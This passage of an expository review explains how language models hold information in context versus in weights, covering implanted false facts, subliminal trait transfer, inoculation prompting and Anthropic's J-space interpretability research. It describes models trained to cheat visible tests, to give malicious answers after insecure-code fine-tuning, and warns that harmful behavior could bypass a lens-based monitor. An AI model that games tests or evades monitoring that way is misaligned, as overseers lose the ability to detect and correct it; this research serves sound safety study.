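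Researchers could run a model on the couch prompt, copy an activation from a point after the word "couch", and patch it into the lamp prompt. If the answer flips, that activation carries information the model uses. The activation might represent only couches, so they would also need to try activations from prompts about pianos and wardrobes. If all of these share a component that flips the answer, and the same component affects the model's answer about whether you need help on the stairs, then the model probably represents the object as too heavy to carry. If each object has its own separate link to the answer, the model may be answering correctly without representing the precondition.

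## Information absorbed in training

A model that answers "drive" whenever a question mentions washing a car learned that habit in training, and its context contains no instruction to do so. Researchers can study such habits by choosing whether to put a piece of information in the model's context or in its weights. To put it in the weights, they fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further on a small set of texts.

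### One fact in two places

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods using facts about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". When Gemini 1.5 Flash had all the sentences in its context, it could nearly always identify the film's director. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the director's name first, it almost never could. It did worse than guessing because it preferred names that had ended other training sentences.

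The fine-tuned model's information resembles the repairer's rule about plugs. It leads from the name to the film, but the model can't use it as a premise when a question starts from the film. This limitation comes from how the model was taught rather than from what weights can hold. When the team had a model write out the sentences' reversals and other consequences and added them to the training texts, fine-tuning did about as well as supplying the information in context. Even without these additions, fine-tuning got some reversals right in a larger set of connected invented facts, where other sentences bore indirectly on the reversed ones.

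*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial grammars through fine-tuning and through examples in context. For most models, fine-tuning worked better when the test strings came from the same grammar as the training strings, though the comparison allowed only 32 examples in context. Still, it makes sense that many small adjustments to the weights would be better suited to learning a statistical pattern than to learning a single fact whose consequences the model has to work out.

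The two routes also differ in what a model can cite. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a marked section of the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When the open model Qwen3-8B answered in line with one of these facts, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. Copies fine-tuned on documents that treated the fact as true usually stated it as their own knowledge.

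This is what we should expect, since a sentence in the context comes with its surroundings, while training leaves only changed weights. Language models can produce references from memory, but they often invent them. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models invented 86% and up to 91.4% of their references. In the paper's own experiments, adding a document's title to the end of its text during training helped models cite passages they had memorized word for word, but not facts they had to paraphrase. A source is another fact the model has to learn, and it has to learn to recall the source from the content it is citing. Citation improved by up to 30.2 percentage points when the training also included questions leading from the title to the facts and from the facts to the title.

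A model may contain some trace of a source even when it can't name one. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes on a model's activations could distinguish names in an answer that came from the context from those that came from the weights, with better results in higher layers. Methods that try to trace an answer to its context do much worse. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that they separated the two sources at close to chance when the context repeated information the model had already learned.

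### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

A model might repeat what its training texts said without treating it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took a fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried the most convincing of 20 system prompts and a method that edits particular weights directly.

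Both the prompt and the documents got models to use the false temperature in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct editing mostly failed. When the team told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, those that had the false claim only in their prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on documents mostly kept it. The document-trained models also kept it through four rounds of argument with another model. One model trained on the cake documents wrote in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

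Models accepted wildly implausible claims less consistently. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Whether such a model believes the law depends on which of the five properties of explicitness we care about, because it can combine the law with other information in one setting and reject it in another.

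Slocum and colleagues also applied a standard truth probe to the models' activations. It classified most of the implanted facts as true and the real ones as false, but it did the same for facts given in the prompt, which models gave up under pressure. So a probe's classification doesn't show how firmly a model holds a fact. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. It may have relied on an incidental feature of style, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

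Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its false fact in the marked section of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that section. On simple questions, the original model followed the fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of answers, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. They also looked for words like "false" and "wrong" using the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation disposes a model to produce. These words appeared in the original model when it processed text based on a false fact, but hardly at all in the trained one.

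This model had the source in its context and still stated the fact without citing it, so the absence of a citation doesn't show that a fact came from the weights. The trained model was also easier to argue out of a fact than a model fine-tuned on that fact alone.

The models represent all of these facts. They reason from them, state them and sometimes defend them. They usually can't give a fact's true origin, and for most of Slocum's facts we can't rule out that something inside the model marks them as different.

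### Facts that no training text stated

Models can also learn facts that appear in none of their training texts. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places identified only by codes such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. They used about 5,000 examples for each place. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the place it was paired with, so the model couldn't identify the place from a nearby city. They also added noise to the distances in case the model had memorized the real ones.

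Afterwards, with no distances in its context and no written reasoning, the model could often say which country City 50337 was in and what people eat there. As a check against lucky guesses, the researchers also asked about the other unnamed places, and the model gave those same answers less often. In other tasks, models trained on single coin flips could report a coin's bias, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function. Performance was unreliable, and the model failed completely on some functions.

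Putting up to 200 of the same documents in the context worked much worse than fine-tuning, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found with celebrities. The experiment used tasks chosen to suit fine-tuning and didn't let the model reason in writing, so it only compares old models under one set of conditions. But the result does bear on when the model worked out the answer. If GPT-3.5 couldn't infer Paris from distances in its context, it probably wasn't recalling distances and inferring Paris from them when asked. More likely, training had already linked the name to Paris.

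The distances resemble Cummins's directions to his house, and the model's earlier training served as the map. Unlike someone who merely follows the directions, the model ended up with something it could name and combine with what it knew about French food. It came to represent explicitly the information that was inexplicit in the training texts.

Training on descriptions can also change a model's behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which a model learned from texts that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, and then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. A model can also generalize from a narrow habit to a broad one. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as if it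 were living in the 19th century. Some models can describe habits they acquired this way.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews experiments in which some training texts confirmed one source's claims and contradicted another's. Models learned more from the source that had proved reliable. Its reliability therefore influenced what they learned, but they may have represented that reliability or may just have learned more readily from texts bearing the source's name, and their behavior would look the same in either case.

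### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment as follows:

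1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as the panda, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They threw out any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.
4. They fine-tuned a control student on sequences from a copy that had received no instruction.
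5. They asked both students for their favorite animal.

Students of panda-loving teachers named the panda more often than control students did. Because the controls also trained on numbers, the difference must come from the teacher's instruction. The effect can be very large. In a version with politicians instead of animals, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%.

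The effect is also erratic. Students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for anything tested. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. But the data needn't be numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teachers wrote faithful paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals, and the students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points.

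Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's number sequences from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The teacher's preference could still be present as a slight bias spread over the whole dataset. If a coin lands heads 52% of the time, you can learn almost nothing about its bias from one toss, but in 10,000 tosses you would expect about 5,200 heads, far more than a fair coin is likely to give.

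Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found such a bias in small models. They counted how often a teacher's answers began with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, which have 160 million weights, these sequences transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference. In the OLMo models they transmitted 5% to 36%. Earlier work on chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect. So the frequencies matter a lot in some models, but the order of the numbers must matter in others.

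### Why imitation can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d, which is a list with one number for each weight. The Jacobian, J, is a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs therefore shift by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

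Δ = η JᵀJd

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the two changes, we multiply them weight by weight and add up the results:

d · Δ = η |Jd|²

The right side is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student adjusts each weight in proportion to how much the adjustment brings its outputs closer to the teacher's. Since d moved the teacher's outputs, the student's adjustments can't on balance go against d. The sum is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the training inputs.

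A toy model has two weights, a and b. Its output on number tasks is 2a + b, and its preference for pandas is a − b. The teacher starts from this model, then raises a by 1 and lowers b by 1, which increases its preference for pandas by 2 and its number output by 1. The student starts from the same original weights and trains only on the teacher's number output. With η at 0.1, one training step raises a by 0.2 and b by 0.1. The student's number output moves halfway to the teacher's, and its preference for pandas increases by 0.1, even though its training data never mentioned pandas and the step raised b, which the teacher had lowered.

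Suppose a student is built differently, so that its number output is a + 2b. Training it to match the same rise increases a by 0.1 and b by 0.2, which lowers its preference for pandas by 0.1. A student acquires the teacher's preference from the numbers only if its weights connect numbers and pandas in the way the teacher's do.

The theorem guarantees an increase in the trait itself only when d is a small training step toward that trait, as in the toy example, and it covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may stop following the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that, in small networks that read handwritten digits, sustained gradient alignment mediates the effect over multiple steps.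 In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was the same model with an extra instruction and unchanged weights, so the theorem is only an analogy there.

### How much the starting model matters

Tang and colleagues tested the shared starting point by pairing Pythia models that differed in their initial random weights, in the order of their original training data, or in both. They counted a student as a success if it favored the target animal more than any control student did:

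| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models was more common than chance would explain, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary, but the effect is much larger with one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in a few percent.

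In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is general. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. They found that transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so "artifact" is too strong, but the effect does seem to depend heavily on how the model is trained.

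The influence of information absorbed in training can also depend on context. One of Nief's student models was trained, under Qwen's standard system prompt, on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%, so testing the student only without the prompt would have revealed little of the effect.

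### What the student represents

The number sequences in subliminal learning can fairly be described as shaping a model without representing the preference they carry. Nothing in them means "panda", and they carry the preference only in combination with the right weights, just as Cummins's directions work only in his neighborhood.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) measured how the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations, and found that students mostly learn to add a similar shift to their own. When Nief and colleagues copied activations from a student into a model without the preference, the preference appeared there too, so the student's activations carry the preference and its answers depend on them. This is good evidence that the student represents something about the animal when it answers, even if it represented nothing about the animal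 in the numbers.

The student's representation of the trait may be quite limited. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) studied students that could also process images. In 53 of 56 cases, training on numbers moved a student's representations of unrelated images closer to the teacher's trait, even when the teacher hated the trait. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the student seems to have picked up the content without the attitude, although some of the attitude does show up in text. Students of teachers that loved the color crimson named it as their favorite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

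The fact that the *teacher* loved pandas is a better candidate for information that the student doesn't represent. It passes the test of influence, since a teacher that loved eagles would have produced a student with different answers. The student had no access to the teacher or its instructions, and a state representing either would have no obvious use. Similarly, the grandson in Denver knows nothing about the trials that determined his cooking time. But nobody has shown that the student lacks such a state, and the ability of probes to pick out implanted facts is a reason not to assume that it does.

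### Stating a trait so that the model doesn't absorb it

If models absorb traits that their training data shows but does not state, stating those traits explicitly might prevent it. Two groups tested this idea in 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems written entirely in capitalized Spanish. The model then answered other questions in capitalized Spanish too. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals instead reduced the use of capitals but not of Spanish.

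The same method worked on more worrying traits. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated those answers, though the models still wrote insecure code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on programs that cheat by passing only the visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to cheat, the models cheated less afterwards and wrote correct programs more often.

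Both groups think the instruction leaves training less to change. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a particular answer in Spanish, and a 90% chance if told to speak Spanish. Standard training pushes the model toward that answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. This factor is 0.999 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so the instruction removes about nine-tenths of the push. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away", because the prompt already accounts for the trait.

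If the explanation is right, an instruction should work only if it brings out the trait. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to the trait did much worse, and in four of five tests, instructions that brought out more of the trait before training also suppressed it better (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, no instruction got the untrained model to cheat, yet several still worked. They may have made cheating more likely, but not enough to show up, or there may be another explanation. Tan and colleagues have more direct evidence from prompts that bring out a trait only in a model that has learned an invented association, such as that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Those prompts inoculated a model after it had learned the association but not before.

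This suggests that explicit learning differs from background learning, much as the Denver cook who allowed for altitude differed from the grandson who copied his grandmother. A model can learn to speak Spanish when asked if its training examples include the instruction to do so, but without that instruction it learns to speak Spanish by default.

But the inoculated model may have learned to respond to a cue without learning the reason behind it. A cook who understood why altitude matters wouldn't add two minutes of cooking time on hearing that the kitchen is *not* at 5,000 feet. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models with a special marker in their instructions, and prompts that negated the instruction often still produced the bad behavior. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models misbehaved again even under some harmless system prompts.

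The trait is therefore still in the weights, and something in the context has to bring it out. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to do this when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity in wording or meaning was a weaker predictor. The result is only a correlation, from two behaviors in one family of models. If it holds up, developers won't always be able to tell from reading a prompt whether it will bring a trait back.

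## The same information used in reasoning and used automatically

Whether a prompt brings back an inoculated trait may depend on the internal state it produces. A prompt can also change what a model can do with information it already has. When Claude continues a text whose lines all break after about 46 characters, it breaks its own lines at about the same length, so it must be keeping track of their length. But its activations don't dispose it to say any numbers while it does this. If someone asks how long the lines are, its activations do dispose it to say numbers, and Claude gives the answer.

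In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied information that a model represents but doesn't state. They found that the model can use some of this information for many purposes and some of it only for routine ones. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they checked the main results on the related models Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

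### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either next or later in the text. Suppose we slightly raise one of the numbers in a token's residual stream at layer n. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final numbers for that token and for any later token that draws on it. Because the change is small, its effects are roughly proportional to its size, so we can make a table of how much each number at layer n affects each number at the last layer. This table is a Jacobian like the one in the theorem about subliminal learning, but it gives the effects of activations instead of weights.

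The table differs from one text to another. In a multiple-choice quiz, the pattern for "spider" might make the model more likely to write "B" just because "B" happens to be the right answer there. To get rid of such accidents, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the tables over 1,000 texts, and within each text over every position t and every position t′ from t onward:

Jₙ = average of ∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(n, t), where t′ ≥ t

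Here h(n, t) is the list of numbers for token t after layer n. The averaging leaves only a pattern's general tendency to lead to a word.

To read an activation, the team multiplies it by Jₙ, rescales the result, and applies W, the model's own table for turning its final numbers into a score for every token:

scores = W × norm(Jₙ × hₙ)

The tokens with the highest scores form a short list of words. Multiplying W by Jₙ also gives each token its own direction at layer n, which the team calls its J-lens vector. The team can use these vectors to change an activation as well as read it. To replace one concept with another, the team calculates how much of each concept's vector the activation contains, swaps the two amounts, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

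A toy activation with only two numbers shows both steps. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (2, 1), the vector for "ant" is (0, 2), and the activation is three "spider" vectors plus one "ant" vector, or (6, 5). Leaving out the rescaling, a word's score is its vector multiplied by the activation, number by number, and added up. "Spider" scores 2 × 6 + 1 × 5 = 17 and "ant" scores 0 × 6 + 2 × 5 = 10, so the lens lists "spider" first. After the swap, the activation is one "spider" vector plus three "ant" vectors, or (2, 7). Now "spider" scores 11 and "ant" scores 14.

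An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the numbers at layer n, as if they came from the final layer. It works well in late layers but mostly gives noise in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer instead of the steps leading to it. On a two-step question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from about a third of the way through the model.

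### The J-space

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so we could reproduce any activation by combining enough J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues limit the J-space to activations we can build by adding positive amounts of a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. They chose this limit because about 25 vectors at a typical position contribute more than random directions would. Together, those vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

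The 25 vectors stand for fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read showed up in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 showed up once the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. The model seems to have represented the category by many of its members at once.

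The lens shows meaningful words only in a band of layers that starts a little over a third of the way through the model and stops shortly before the end. In the last few layers, it just shows the next word.

Information in the J-space reaches much of the rest of the model. Within the band, MLP blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads specialize in copying J-space contents from one token to another. The team disabled the 1% of heads that did the most copying. At the layers where disabling them had the most effect, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-space stayed the same, compared with 86% when the team disabled random heads. Yet the model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

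The paper's title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many specialized processes at once.

### Concepts that a model reasons with

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept of a spider with that of an ant inside the model, which changed its answer from eight legs to six. They then ran the same test on 50 questions that require the model to infer an unstated concept before answering, replacing that concept with a random one from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

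Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17 percent earlier than directly swapping the answer "eight" for "six", which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the vector for "spider" contained a little of the vector for "eight", and the animal swap worked only by planting the answer "six", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model computes 21, then 42, then 49, and these numbers appear in the J-space in that order. When the team replaced 42 with 63, the model moved toward 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it moved toward 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which step it entered, so the later steps must have been operating on it. But replacing the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. The model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result there.

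Stich's test for a belief is whether it can combine with almost any other belief. The team replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered for China each time. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries at normal strength, but in none for number words. So a model's representation of a country comes close to passing Stich's test. The number words are harder to interpret, because the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of "three" may not line up with the J-lens vector for the word.

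The swaps show that the J-space matters for these answers, but other parts of the activation might matter just as much. To find out, the team identified each unstated concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. Only 10% to 15% of the variance of the resulting pattern lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 two-step questions. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the team also held the J-space at its original values. The larger part of the representation therefore affected these answers mostly by way of the smaller part. (The smaller part also turns out to matter more for what the model can report.)

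### A passage in Spanish

The next experiment tested several uses of one piece of information, the language of a passage. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages whose language was obvious but not named. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The researchers replaced the language in the J-space with another at the tokens of the question.

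After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It gave "bonjour" instead of "hola" as the word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed the change of language if the passage contained a French sentence.

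Across eight passages, the answers followed the swap on essentially every trial in the first two kinds of task, but hardly changed in the other two. The name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four. So even information in the J-space may play no part in a given task, just as a probe can find information that a model isn't using.

The swap applied only to the question, so a model continuing the passage could still have identified the language from the passage itself, including from whatever the J-space contained there. The result shows that continuing a text doesn't depend on how the J-space represents its language at the question. It doesn't show whether the J-space helped earlier, while the model was processing the passage.

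### Line lengths and parts of speech

The line-length experiment makes the swap at every position. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue the text, state the length, or give the first letter of the length written as a word. The swap turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties. For one passage the results were:

| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Response before the swap | Response after the swap |
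|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break in about the right place | Same place |
| State the length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial across 11 passages, and the differences between the tasks persisted. The first-letter task is especially useful because the model never writes a number. The number is in the J-space because the model uses it in a further step, not just because the model is about to write it.

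The swap didn't move the line breaks, but this is weak evidence on its own because the J-space held hardly any numbers to swap. The model still broke its lines correctly without those numbers, which is stronger evidence. In the Spanish experiment, the J-space did contain the concept, and swapping it made no difference to the continuation. Together, the two results make a good case that some tasks don't rely on the J-space for information that other tasks get from it.

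In another example, the team asked the model to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective. It chose "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the J-space while the model read the passage. When the team instead asked what part of speech would come next, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions, and the model answered correctly. The same thing happened with the past tense, with a writer's dialect, register and tone, and with whether the next clause was plural. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions in the J-space.

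### Outside the J-space but still represented

Earlier research had found that language models represent the length of a line in their activations, so the line breaks are not a case of inexplicit information in Cummins's sense. For tense, Gurnee and colleagues show the representation directly. They built a probe for past tense and removed the part of it that lay in the J-space. A sentence in the past tense raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list of words. The model therefore represents the tense, but outside the J-space.

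The opposite also happens. The team showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose by several standard deviations in the J-space, but the reading from a similar probe for Python code outside the J-space barely changed. The model was representing the idea of Python without treating the code as Python. This fits Dienes and Perner's distinction between having a content and taking it as a fact.

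Under the five properties of explicitness, line length is tokened while the model continues a text, and is quickly usable for deciding where to break a line. The evidence suggests it isn't combinable or reportable at that point. Line length is like the shift between Julesz's dot patterns, which lets people see depth although they don't know that it does. But asking people about the shift doesn't help them notice it, whereas asking a model about line length brings numbers into the J-space.

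Gurnee and colleagues describe this as pulling the information into the J-space on demand, though they haven't identified the mechanism. The model might copy a count that it keeps anyway, or it might count again in response to the question, as Hess's men might look again at the girl's pupils. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by altering the count outside the J-space and checking whether the line breaks and the stated length both change.

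The tense probe is the most important of these results for the strict question. A researcher who relied on the lens alone would have concluded that nothing in the model represented the past tense. An empty J-space is therefore no evidence that information is unrepresented.

### Removing the contents of the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out what the J-space does in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors from the activation at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid interfering with its ability to say the answer while they disrupted its reasoning. Widening the band removed more vectors.

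The heaviest removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to near zero. The removal changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less. Where it did change them, the model stayed fluent but made generic guesses, for example about the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

The team also tried 14 tasks. Even the heaviest removal had almost no effect on these:

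- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- picking the odd one out
- finding an answer in a passage
- judging whether a text is positive or negative
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Sonnet 4.5's performance on several other tasks fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These tasks were analogies, simple ciphers, summaries, trivia questions, two-step questions, translation and sonnets.

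On school math problems, the model's scores fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The team attributes this to the model being able to read written steps back from the context instead of having to hold them in the J-space. If that's right, a model depends less on its J-space for information it has already stated.

Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, but the trivia results don't fit this claim well. Multiple-choice questions also test factual knowledge and were unaffected, so perhaps the model needs the J-space to produce an answer but not to recognize one. The summary's claim that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space is too sweeping, given how much better Claude did when it wrote out its math.

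These results also make it hard to say which tasks are automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. But then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space, and the experiments would only show which tasks those are. Their rough criterion is that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass a result to whatever operation the context calls for, but they admit that they can't predict whether a new task will meet it.

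Whether a model needs to represent a concept explicitly can depend on what it has to do with that concept. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower hinted at France. The model had to name either the country described or a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Across 63 prompts of this kind, removing the implied concept from the earlier layers of the J-space band left naming almost unchanged, but the model gave the concept it was supposed to avoid about five times as often. Removing another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The model seems to need "France" in the J-space in these layers to avoid the obvious answer, but not to give it.

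### Replications and outside commentary

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so independent tests have to use other models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. The spider example on Gemma 3 4B is also consistent with them. *JLence* reimplements the method from scratch for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. Its Jacobian agrees to within 1% to 2% with a direct check that changes the activations slightly and measures the effect. This supports the calculation, but it doesn't show whether the J-space plays the same role in small models as in Claude.

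Nanda's replication is one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited. The cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) wrote another, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the research, and they call the findings a landmark but point out differences from the brain. For example, activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, while information in a language model passes through the layers only once for each token. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory, far fewer than 25, but Dehaene and Naccache think that many of the 25 vectors are redundant, as the word lists suggest.

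Their commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, who added experiments in response. In one, the model saw sequences in which the first word determined the last, such as "violin" and "river", sometimes with other words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the sequence harder to complete when the gap was long, but not when the two words were next to each other. This fits the idea that the J-space matters for holding information until the model needs it.

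Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, are less sure that the model has a global workspace. They consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness from research on the internals of language models, but remain very uncertain whether such models have experiences.

### What the lens can miss

The lens has one vector for each token, so it can identify only concepts whose names are single tokens. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, shows up as two words, and "photosynthesis" shows up only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built another version from passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words. This version identified "photosynthesis", and using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But it requires a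 vocabulary chosen in advance, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the answer.

Even when the words are right, the lens doesn't show how they are related. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can guess that the model is representing a spider as having eight legs, but the list would look the same if the model were representing eight spiders. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

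The lens detects almost nothing in the first third of the layers, either because those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or because the lens can't read them. An experiment prompted partly by Dehaene and Naccache's questions gives some evidence on this. The team replaced a country's name in a sentence with a numerical blend of two countries and varied the proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about the layer where the J-space begins, it switched sharply from one country to the other. The team measured this without the lens, so something in the model does change at that depth. However, the early layers might still contain information that the model could report and the lens can't read.

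Gurnee and colleagues also warn against relying on the lens to monitor a model's plans. If a model can break lines in the right place without using the J-space, it might also carry out a harmful behavior that way, provided training had reinforced the behavior often enough.

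## Detecting influence that the system does not state

A harmful process that bypassed the J-space would still affect the model's behavior, so researchers usually start there when looking for unstated influence. They change one feature of the input, keep the rest the same and compare the model's decisions. If the decisions differ, they check whether the feature appears in the model's written reasoning.

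### Counting flipped decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this procedure. They call a feature an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

- Adding the feature flips the model's decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain.
- When a decision flips, the model's reasoning cites the feature in no more than 30% of cases.

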